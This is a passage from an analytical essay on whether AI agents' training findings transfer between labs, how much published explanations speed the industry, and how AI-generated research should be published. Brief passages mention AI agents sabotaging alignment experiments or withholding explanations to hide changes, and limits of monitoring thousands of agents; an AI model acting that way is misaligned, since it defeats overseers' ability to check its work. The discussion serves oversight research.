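The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's announcement of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding. The other recovered 0.75 in maths but made coding worse. The team could retune the settings for each task but not change the methods. The results are therefore evidence that a method can work on a new task with retuned settings, but they don't show whether the original settings would have worked.

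The next test was on Claude Sonnet 4, using the software and data that Anthropic uses for its products. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, it had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the Qwen models. The best method recovered 0.97 and seems never to have been tested on Sonnet 4.

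The failed method was also perfectly readable. It combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own opinion, according to how reliable each seems. Suppose the strong model thinks there is an 80% chance that reply A is better, and the teacher, who is right 70% of the time, picks B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model has no opinion and starts at 50%, the same sum gives 30%, and the method just follows the teacher. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, something like this happened with Sonnet 4. Its preferences between the replies, at least as the team measured them, were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that a better way of asking the model for its opinion might have worked.

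So the failure supports the claim that findings from small experiments often depend on conditions that don't hold elsewhere, which is broader than premise 3. It doesn't support the contrast between search results and explanations, because the people who moved this method understood it and it still failed. Their understanding did help them work out what had gone wrong and what to try next, which would have been much harder with only a table of forty settings.

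### Methods that survived a move

A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, had better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on one behaviour at a time. Each method was a program that trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result on several tests.

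For each of the ten behaviours, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied strong methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They chose these methods partly by their results on that test, so the fairest evidence comes from a further check in which an AI auditor invents new situations and talks to the model over several turns. In that check, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every case.

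Several differences from the April study could explain the better transfer. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and when the researchers used only one test, the results did not generalise. This suggests that a lab can partly control whether its search results transfer. About three-quarters of the methods also made their training examples from the model's own answers, which probably helped because such a method produces new data to suit whichever model it trains.

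Moving a method to a larger model is still easier than moving it to a competitor's stack. The same researchers ran both tests, and they had a good description of every method. Before each trial, the agent wrote a short paper covering the method's purpose, data and settings, and a monitor rejected the method if the paper left out anything a reader would need to repeat it. The agents' reasons for expecting a method to work were untested guesses, but the results were much more readable than assumed in premise 3.

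In the study's final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 ran its search directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so the result isn't evidence that a solution found on a smaller model transfers to a leading one. This early version had not yet had most of Anthropic's training for good behaviour. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on the alignment score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%.

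Karpathy's autoresearch is a cleaner example of a search result that worked on a larger model. In March 2026 his agent worked on nanochat, his code for training small language models. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (2026), the agent kept about 20 changes from 700 trials, and all of them carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

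This test used one codebase with one owner, so it measured transfer across model sizes, not between labs. Nanochat is also well suited to that kind of transfer. The project aims to train a series of models of different sizes, and changes should generalise across depths, according to its contribution guide as reproduced by Mintlify. Some of the 20 changes fixed omissions in Karpathy's code. For example, one set of numbers in the model had no regularisation, meaning nothing discouraged them from growing too large. A lab whose code never had that fault would gain nothing from the fix.

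The speed contest that produced Muon has a longer history. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed it in April 2026. In just under two years, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four records were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. One agent rewrote part of the loss calculation to run faster on the chip, and another improved how a small program reads memory. A third, called Station, changed the learning-rate schedule and found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

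METR judged all four contributions to be shallow or moderate in depth. It found them similar to recent human entries but warned that four cases are too few to tell the two groups apart. Shallow and moderate contributions of every kind accounted for about 21x of the total 31x speed-up. Station's discovery about the ignored setting is easy to explain but applies to only one script, while a faster memory pattern might help anyone with the same kind of chip. METR expects tricks that work only at small scale to be of little use for leading models, whoever finds them.

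Some groups release their search results for anyone to use. In 2023 Chen and colleagues published Lion, an optimiser found by an automated search over programs. A lab can copy Lion exactly, but the re-tests of optimisers showed that it can't safely reuse its own AdamW settings with Lion. Prime Intellect released the agents' notes, scripts and configurations from its contest entry, along with the logs of about 10,000 runs, including the failures.

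No one seems to have published an experiment testing one leading lab's tuned configuration in another's stack. The closest case is probably the three coefficients in Muon's formula, which worked unchanged at Moonshot. On the available evidence, premise 3 is fairly safe for numbers tied to a particular run length, dataset or model size. It is much weaker for programs and methods, which agents increasingly produce.

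### Reading a search result afterwards

A result that nobody could explain when the search found it may be explained later. One of autoresearch's 20 changes concerned attention, which scores each earlier word for relevance. Before nanochat compares the lists of numbers behind these scores, it scales them to a standard length, which keeps training stable. The agent found that the code lacked a multiplier after this step, so the model spread its attention too widely.

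A simplified calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the scaling limits every score to between −1 and 1, and one earlier word matches perfectly and scores 1 while 999 others score 0. Each word's share of the attention is proportional to e raised to its score, so the matching word gets 2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 999), or about 0.3%. If the code first multiplies every score by 10, that word gets about 96%. Anyone who sees this can predict that other models with the same scaling and no multiplier will have the same problem. The search produced a one-line code change, and a reader can work out the explanation from it in a few minutes.

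Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they could still understand their agents' ideas, and that understanding and checking a solution took them far less time than coming up with it would have. One method kept the training examples whose labels agreed with those of similar examples, which is unusual but not hard to follow. This is a problem for the argument, because a lab that publishes its code changes but withholds its explanations would protect very little in such a case.

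*Auto-Research Arena* contains the best evidence that reading a result can make it more useful. All six winning programs did worse than the original script when run for an hour. Chen, Ge and colleagues then collected the ideas from all the searches into a library of 32 findings, grouped in nine families, and gave it to an agent for a new search with one-hour trials. The agent could pick, combine and simplify ideas. Its program scored 0.9112 bits per byte after an hour, better than the original script's 0.9295 at the same model size.

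One finding in the library was a way to shrink a model by using the same layer eight times, with separate multipliers to adjust how much each pass changes the signal. The researchers recognised this as close to recent published work on looped transformers. Unlike the programs' learning-rate schedules, this description doesn't depend on whether training lasts ten minutes or an hour. The comparison leaves some doubt about how much the library helped, because the new search could also tune its settings for hour-long runs, and that alone might have beaten the original script. A second search with the same budget but no library would resolve this.

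Many search results are hard to explain this way. Karpathy's agent also found better values for AdamW's internal settings, and there may be no short reason why one value beats its neighbour. A reader can also invent a reason that is wrong. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest that mixup helped on their second task because there were 100 classes, but the model was also larger, so that is only a guess. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to check. Premise 3 might then become truer over time. The researchers suggest training the agents to be legible, which would help safety researchers and, if the argument is right, help the findings spread.

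### Copying the search instead of the result

A rival that can't use another lab's settings can run the same kind of search on its own stack, because the search method is easy to obtain. For the overnight run mentioned earlier, Tobias Lütke of Shopify told an AI agent to read Karpathy's code and build a version for a project of his own. The resulting model beat his previous one, which was twice the size. By 13 March, he had also released a plugin so that others could do the same (Willison, 2026). Another company, Hyperspace AI, set 35 agents to work on the idea.

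More systems followed within months. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists some that apply similar loops to post-training, to the software that runs finished models, and to finding attacks on those models. Anthropic has released the search system from its August study so others can use it on their own models. Karpathy wrote of such automated search, in a post that Kahn quotes, "All LLM frontier labs will do this."

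A lab may not need an AI agent to tune a fixed list of settings. Ferreira and colleagues found that established search tools reached a configuration about as good as a code-editing agent's, roughly four times faster. But on the nine broader tasks in *Auto-Research Arena*, TPE, the established tool tested there, came last. It got the model down to 26 million parameters at the required quality, while the best agent reached 13 million, because agents can redesign the model and TPE can only adjust the settings on its list.

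In *Athanor*, an automated search matched a company's post-training results without the original recipe. Four agents started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which Alibaba had released without post-training, and tried to turn it into a useful assistant. After 104 hours and about $12,000, their version scored 67.3 on the tests they had used during the search and 48.2 on tests they had not. Alibaba's post-trained version scored 66.5 and 47.9. The agents had no stronger model to learn from, though they knew a good deal about post-training from public research. If a few agents can match a company's result in under five days, it matters less that the company's exact settings would have been useless elsewhere.

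Defenders of premise 3 can reply that a rival still has to pay for its own search, whereas it gets an explanation for free. How much this matters depends on the size of each trial. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 hours of chip time, all on a model with 124 million parameters. If a search needed 700 trials that each used 1,000 chips for a day, it would take 16.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost $42 million, which is more than many labs could spend on settings alone.

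However, labs have good reason to avoid such searches, because they can tune a small model and use a learning-rate scaling rule to adjust the result for a large one. Karpathy imagines swarms of agents doing much the same, testing ideas on small models and trying only the best on larger ones. Labs therefore have to pay the full price of a search mainly for settings that can't be studied at small scale. For those settings, a leading lab's results may well stay with that lab for some time, since only a few companies could afford to repeat the work.

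A rival's search also needs ideas to test, which makes explanations and searches hard to separate. In one version of Prime Intellect's experiment, the two agents could only test ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither improved on the baseline. In the other versions they could read the public contest entries, and both beat the human record, partly by combining and tuning published variants of Muon. Much of the value of these searches came from ideas that were already public.

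Using an explanation also takes some compute. By the rough estimate in the previous section, testing one published method takes about 3,100 chip-hours. Prime Intellect's whole search took four to five times as many. The models differed too much in size for a precise comparison, but both amounts are small for a company that trains large models.

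## How much one shared explanation adds across the industry

According to premise 4, an explanation raises capabilities across the industry, while a search result raises them at one lab. To test this, we need to know how much of the labs' progress comes from knowledge they share, and how much a single finding adds to that progress.

### Shared progress and "secret sauce"

Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know why some scored higher than others on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of what language models can do, so they fitted an equation to the scores:

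ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + company + remainder

Here s is a model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The period term has one value for each of three periods, and it rises when models improve for reasons other than compute. The company term has one value for each developer. The remainder covers whatever is particular to a single model.

Each term can be converted into a compute multiplier. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the left side. For the same compute and developer, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) were 0.692 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). That difference is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10 to the power of 0.692 ÷ 0.789, or about 7.5x. If progress was steady, that is roughly 3.5x a year.

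The differences between developers were larger, with some getting up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile.

At the frontier, though, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took nearly 5,000 times as much compute to train. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 higher on the equation's scale. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the company term 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models. Everything the field learned in common therefore added about a quarter as much as compute did, and any one published explanation can only have been a small part of that.

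Shared knowledge mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally. So if explanations do spread, their main effect may be to reduce the compute needed to reach capabilities that models already have.

Developers of closed models rarely disclose their compute, so some of these figures depend on outside estimates. The researchers got similar results when they excluded the most speculative estimates. They left out reasoning models, which have driven much of the progress since.

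### What the two terms leave unclear

Mertens and colleagues call the period term shared progress, but it would be the same size whether one lab published an idea and the others copied it or every lab thought of it independently. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had its own reasoning model working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is true, Anthropic had probably done much of the work already, but the equation would still count the result as shared progress.

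The term also includes gains that spread without anyone learning a method. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models derive from 211 base models. A small developer who fine-tunes one of Alibaba's open models inherits Alibaba's efficiency without learning how the company achieved it. To measure how explanations spread, researchers would need to know when each lab adopted each technique and where it got the idea. Such a public record exists for Muon but not for most techniques.

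The 7.5x figure is also unstable. In the full sample, all of the gain came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, which is odd if findings spread steadily. The same formula gives about 2.2x for the 122 models from major developers, which is not statistically significant, and about 51x for the larger half of those models.

The company term is just as mixed. Mertens and colleagues say it may reflect fine-tuning methods, good datasets, stronger "teacher" models to learn from, or excellent engineering. A departing researcher could pass on a fine-tuning method, but not a dataset or a teacher model. Data may explain much of Microsoft's multiplier, which is about 60x relative to small developers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Microsoft's Phi models as a good example of what synthetic (machine-made) training data can do.

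The study also uses only one term per company for the whole period. If a lab discovered a valuable secret in mid-2024, part of the gain would be counted in the remainder, along with luck and specialisation. The study is good evidence that some developers are much more efficient than others, but it can't be used to estimate how much of their advantage an explanation could pass on to other labs.

### Copying and the tenfold compute gap

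In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI asked whether labs that spend so much less could catch up by copying. A finding that helps every lab equally doesn't close the gap. If it makes compute 1.1 times as effective, a lab with 1,000 units gets the equivalent of 1,100 and a rival with 100 gets the equivalent of 110, so the ratio is still ten to one.

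To close the gap, copying would have to help the poorer lab much more than the richer one, and Epoch AI doubts that it does, because the richer labs copy too. Copying also doesn't remove the cost of experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI can study everything the leaders make public, but they still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Epoch AI also cites an estimate from economics that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI admits the comparison is loose, but the benefit is far too small to suggest that spillovers could make up for a tenfold difference.

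Some findings help the richer lab more even when everyone adopts them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of language model. The transformer's advantage was 6.3x for a training run of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26x for one of 3 × 10¹⁶. Publishing a finding like that today could widen the leading lab's lead.

The same study attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Most of the rest came from the better balance between model size and training text that DeepMind's 2022 formula provided. The researchers extrapolated from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, so the shares are rough. Still, both advances were public, and they show how much a single published finding can add, although neither was an explanation in the sense used here.

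Despite the compute gap, labs that release their models' weights are not far behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag grew to six months if the open model had to score higher outright. The average difference in score was 8 points.

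Other comparisons give similar or longer lags:

- Epoch AI found an average of three months in an earlier analysis, which ran to October 2025.
- For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months.
- According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which could mean that the true lag is closer to eight months than four.

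These lags indicate roughly how long a leading lab's secrets keep it ahead. They don't show how much explanations contribute, because they cover every way of catching up, including independent discovery, copying, distillation and extra compute.

### Converting a multiplier into months

A compute multiplier is easier to judge as a number of months of ordinary progress. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, a finding with multiplier m is worth

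months = 12 × ln(m) ÷ ln(r)

Karpathy's agent achieved a multiplier of about 1.1x with its 20 changes. If efficiency triples each year, a finding of that size equals about 1.0 month of progress (12 × ln 1.1 ÷ ln 3). If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it equals about 0.6 months.

Researchers disagree widely about the yearly rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers it from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' capabilities with the compute used to train them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates and gives the most weight to the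 one based on prices.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a 1.1x finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5x | 1.2 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3x | 1.0 month |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 0.6 months |
| Epoch AI (one researcher's best guess) | 10x | 0.5 months |
| MIRI | 60x | 0.3 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's guess of about 4x. Anson Ho at Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, and says the figure might change from day to day.

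One reason for the disagreement is that differences between labs can look like progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that were a monthly trend, training would become roughly 240 million (5¹²) times more efficient in a year. More careful methods have a milder version of the same problem. Ho concedes that one of his papers falsely assumed all labs had equally good software at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

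Labs also keep adding compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year. Multiplying that by a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives 15x a year, so a 1.1x finding is worth only about 13 days of total progress.

A 1.1x improvement looks more important when compared only with others that help equally at every scale. One of the estimates that Tadepalli pools counts only these improvements, which added up to about 2.6x between 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year. By that measure, one new 1.1x improvement of this kind is worth more than a year of such progress.

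The size of the gain is often less certain than the yearly rate. At a threefold yearly rate, Moonshot's estimate of 1.9x for Muon would equal seven months of progress, while the 1.1x that independent testers measured on a 1.2-billion-parameter model would equal one month of progress.

### From one lab to the industry

The average gain across labs is the gain per adopting lab times the share of labs that adopt the finding, counted only until they would have found it themselves. If one of ten labs publishes a 1.1x finding and five of the other nine adopt it, each adopter gains about 1.0 month at a threefold yearly rate, and the average gain across the nine is 1.0 × 5/9, or about 0.6 months.

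The gain begins when the adopters have tested the finding and trained a new model, say three months after publication. Suppose they would otherwise have found it and been using it nine months after publication. The other labs are then an average of 0.6 months further along than they would have been for those six months, and the gain then ends. Averaged over the first year, the gain is 0.3 months, or about nine days. At a sixfold rate, it is about five days.

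The adoption rate and dates are invented, but they show what the result depends on. Publication adds nothing if the other labs would have had the finding within three months anyway, but the gain could last for years if nobody else was close to it. Large findings matter far more than small ones, because a 10x multiplier equals about 25 months of progress at a threefold yearly rate. Amodei says multipliers of that size are found only once in a while, so most published explanations will probably add days or weeks, though a rare one could add years.

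The figures above include only the one-off gain from an explanation, which may also speed up later research. If it made a lab's efficiency improve 5% faster on a logarithmic scale, the lab would gain another 0.6 months of progress every year, and after 20 months this would equal the original 1.1x gain. The µP rule has probably sped up research in this way, since it lets labs run their searches on small models. Nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is, and it is probably the best reason to think the figures above are too low.

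### The frontier, the average and the lead

A finding can affect the most capable model, the average lab, and the gap between the leader and its nearest rival in different ways. In the argument, a rise "across the industry" covers all three as if they were one outcome.

In a hypothetical industry of ten labs, the leader has 100 units of effective compute (actual compute multiplied by efficiency), the second lab has 80 and the other eight have 10 each. The table compares a published explanation worth 1.1x with a secret search result worth 1.3x to the leader. The average gain counts every lab equally, and the lead is the leader's effective compute divided by the second lab's.

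| | Leader | Average gain per lab | Lead over second lab | Total for all ten labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | – | 1.25x | 260 |
| Explanation that is new to every lab | 110 | 10% | 1.25x | 286 |
| Explanation the leader already had | 100 | 9% | 1.14x | 276 |
| Search result the leader keeps secret | 130 | 3% | 1.63x | 290 |

The explanation helps the average lab more than the secret search result does, as premise 4 predicts. A secret at one lab would have to provide a gain of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6x, to match it on that measure. But the secret search result raises the frontier three times as much, from 100 to 130 instead of 110. It even adds slightly more to the industry's total, because the leader has so much of the compute. Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends on whether we count labs or compute.

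The third row of figures may be the most realistic for a small explanation, since the leading labs are the most likely to have found it already. If they have, publishing it doesn't move the frontier, and even a secret 1.01x improvement at the leading lab moves it further.

Someone who mainly fears the most capable model therefore has more reason to worry about the secret search result. The industry average matters more for misuse. Mertens and colleagues point out that efficiency gains below the frontier also lower costs for malicious users, though not necessarily for the most advanced systems.

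It is harder to judge whether a bigger lead is good, because the leader can delay a release for more testing but also has more power over everyone else. The actual lead is small. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points on its index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. If 8 points correspond to about six months, as in the stricter comparison of open and closed models, that 2-point lead is worth about six weeks. A 1.1x finding is worth two to four weeks, so a leader that publishes one its rival lacks could lose much of its lead, even though the industry as a whole barely advances.

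A secret configuration can also lead to further gains. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to speed up their own research by running more copies of the best AI systems than their competitors can. A leader that trains a better model with the configuration could use that model to look for the next improvement. Rivals might match the configuration by rerunning the search on their own stacks, but by then the leader would have been using the better model for research for months.

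## How AI-generated findings about training should be published

A published explanation of training probably moves the average lab forward by days or weeks, with a small chance of far more. Premise 5 is that labs should therefore take more care over publishing AI-generated explanations. The premise matters in practice only if a lab should sometimes withhold an explanation when it would publish an equally valuable search result. Whether it should depends on how the explanation affects safety as well as on how far it spreads.

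Safety researchers argued over a similar question in 2023. They were discussing interpretability findings made by people, but most of their positions also apply to explanations of training.

### The debate over publishing interpretability work

One position was to decide case by case, comparing how far a piece of work helps people align models with how far it helps them build stronger ones. Its supporters suggested releasing work in stages. A researcher who had found a familiar kind of circuit in one more model could submit the result to a conference straight away. If she had a new account of how language models store information, which might lead to a better design, she would first send a private draft to a few people she trusted. One reason for caution was that nobody can take back a finding once it is online. Another was that most of the harm would probably come from a few major findings,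 so a group that has published five minor ones without trouble has learned little about what a major one would do.

Interpretability's effects on safety and capabilities are hard to compare because they tend to grow together. A tool that shows how a model deceives people would probably also show where the model wastes computation. By 2023 interpretability had done little for either capabilities or safety, so it may have been harmless only because the tools didn't work very well yet.

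In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he thought that if the field became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would run into serious capability improvements first, and would need to be working in private by then. He wanted a network of people in different organisations who would share findings freely with each other and commit not to use them to advance the capabilities frontier. He also said that closing down direct capabilities research was much more important than closing down interpretability research.

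Explanations of training are closer to that direct research. People can use an explanation of why one batch size works better than another to train better models, whatever the reason for studying it. Under Soares's priorities, a lab would make much of this work private well before it closed its interpretability team.

His critics replied that the effect on capabilities is small. Many people work full-time on making training more efficient and find it difficult, so someone studying something else will rarely manage it by accident. The critics also pointed out that there are few safety researchers. Suppose 100 people work on safety and 5,000 on capabilities, and a paper on circuits saves a month for every safety researcher but for only one in a hundred capabilities researchers. Relative to the size of each field, the paper helps safety a hundred times as much. This reply is much weaker for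 an explanation of training, because most of the 5,000 could use it. If it saved each of them a month, safety would no longer gain more per person.

In another reply, a commenter on Soares's post compared interpretability tools to software libraries such as PyTorch, which became good because thousands of people used them, complained and fixed small things. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. For comparison, the 1.1x finding in the previous section's invented example put other labs about nine days ahead, averaged over a year, so reaching six months would take about twenty such findings in the same year.

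Outsiders can correct a published explanation, although it doesn't improve with use as a library does. Kosson and colleagues could challenge the explanation behind the µP rule because it was public.

### When publication helps the defender

The 2023 debate followed a similar one in 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest versions for some months because people might use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Many of OpenAI's critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually publish it soon after warning the maker.

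Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that arguments about disclosing software flaws don't automatically apply to AI. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because somebody can write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Other flaws can't be fixed this way. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only real remedy was to replace the locks. Some findings, such as the design of a uranium centrifuge, have almost no defensive use.

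Their framework covers deliberate misuse, and an appendix extends it to careless use of a technology. Under that extension, the "attacker" for a training finding is a lab that uses it to build a stronger model without making it safer, and the "defender" is anyone who uses the same finding to make models safer, though the two are often the same company.

Explanations of training fall at different points on this scale. Suppose AI agents work out that rewarding confident answers teaches models to bluff. A lab can fix this by changing its training data, but the fix takes effect only when the lab trains another model, and every lab has to make the change itself. That is harder than updating a program and easier than changing the locks on every building. An explanation that only makes training cheaper is more like the centrifuge, though it also helps safety researchers who train models themselves.

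On the attacker's side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the attacker would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a finding but not to discover it. The theory of absorptive capacity implied the same about labs somewhat behind the leaders. They add that the zone differs for each part of a publication. Scientific insight matters most to skilled groups that had not quite reached it themselves, and working code matters most to less skilled groups, since skilled ones could rebuild the code from the paper. This gives premise 5 some support. A lab near the frontier would learn more from an explanation than from a rival's script, while a lab further back would benefit more from the script.

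When a lab uses estimates like those in the previous section, it can fairly subtract the months after rivals would have discovered a finding independently. But under the framework, a researcher cannot argue that publication is harmless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every lab argued this way, nobody would hold anything back. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

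They tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They were thinking of fake text and cloned voices, and they did not count the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether explanations of training should be published.

### What a ban on explanations would reward

The most serious objection to withholding explanations is that it encourages labs to stop producing them. If a lab published search results at once but sent explanations to a review that takes months, a team that asked its agents only for better settings would publish before a team that also asked why the settings work. Researchers care about this because papers help them get their next job. After a few years of such a rule, the lab's models would depend on thousands of choices that nobody had asked an agent to explain.

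The next model would then be harder to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a post on what companies should track as AI systems take over research, warns that people may lose oversight of the research process and that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments. Suppose an agent removes a small part of the training data and the score goes up. If the agent explains why it did this, an overseer can test the explanation by training a small model with and without that data. Without an explanation, she has only the new list of files and must guess what the change was for, so an agent with something to hide would have an incentive not to explain.

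Defenders of withholding can reply that overseers can learn about a finding without a public paper. In September 2026 Anthropic repeated its plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the evaluators would have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what employees get. A lab could show them every explanation its agents produce without publishing any.

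An outside reviewer has already publicly disagreed with a lab on a related matter. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. In earlier research, METR had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey involved. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

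The reply works only if the explanations exist, so the lab would have to make sure they are written even if it doesn't publish them. It could require its agents to explain every change that goes into a large model and file the explanations for the evaluators. It could also withhold search results until the file is complete, so that a team would gain nothing by not looking for an explanation.

A closed review also has fewer readers to catch mistakes. For example, OpenAI said on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until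 then, nobody else can look for mistakes, and mathematicians complain that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely. Evaluators inside an AI lab would have the same problem, with far more material to check.

### When AI systems write the findings

Anthropic has published figures on how much AI-generated research there might be to publish. Its R&D Automation Index, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*, rates research tasks from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 4 work made up 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. No area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

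About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Its monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck inside the company. Outside evaluators who received every explanation these agents wrote could read only a small sample.

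In one week in July, safety work used about 12% of the computing power that went to Anthropic's AI-driven research. If explanations came in proportion to computing power, about seven in eight would be about something other than safety. Raj notes Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing many chips, so the true proportion could be quite different.

The index measures work rather than findings. The best evidence of what happens when AI-generated results reach the public in bulk comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covered attempts at ten set problems in February. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts at once, in 372 families of related results, which it had produced by posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. According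 to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the average result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

Checking takes much longer than that. If a referee needed 40 hours for each manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. Checking the same number of claims about training would also require chips. By the earlier rough estimate, testing one method takes 16 machine-days, so testing 722 would take almost 32 years on one eight-chip machine and cost about $5.5 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. A leading lab could pay this and spread the work over hundreds of machines, but a university group couldn't. Publishing AI-generated explanations unsorted would therefore help the richest labs most, even though everyone could download them.

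### Explanations that sound right and aren't

According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after the release and revised fourteen others. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two more relied on it. Agents that read each other's explanations of training could spread mistakes in the same way, with one agent building on another's false explanation.

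Mathematicians at least have a program, Lean, that can check a proof step by step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a Lean proof. But a proof can pass this check while the paper published with it describes something else. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the checked code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

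The same mismatch could also occur in training, where no equivalent of Lean exists. A change might work through a different mechanism from the one the agent describes. The best available check is to derive a new prediction from the agent's explanation and test it in an experiment. This check matters more when agents try many changes. If they tried 4,000 useless changes and each had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about 200 would look good, and a language model can write a convincing explanation for each.

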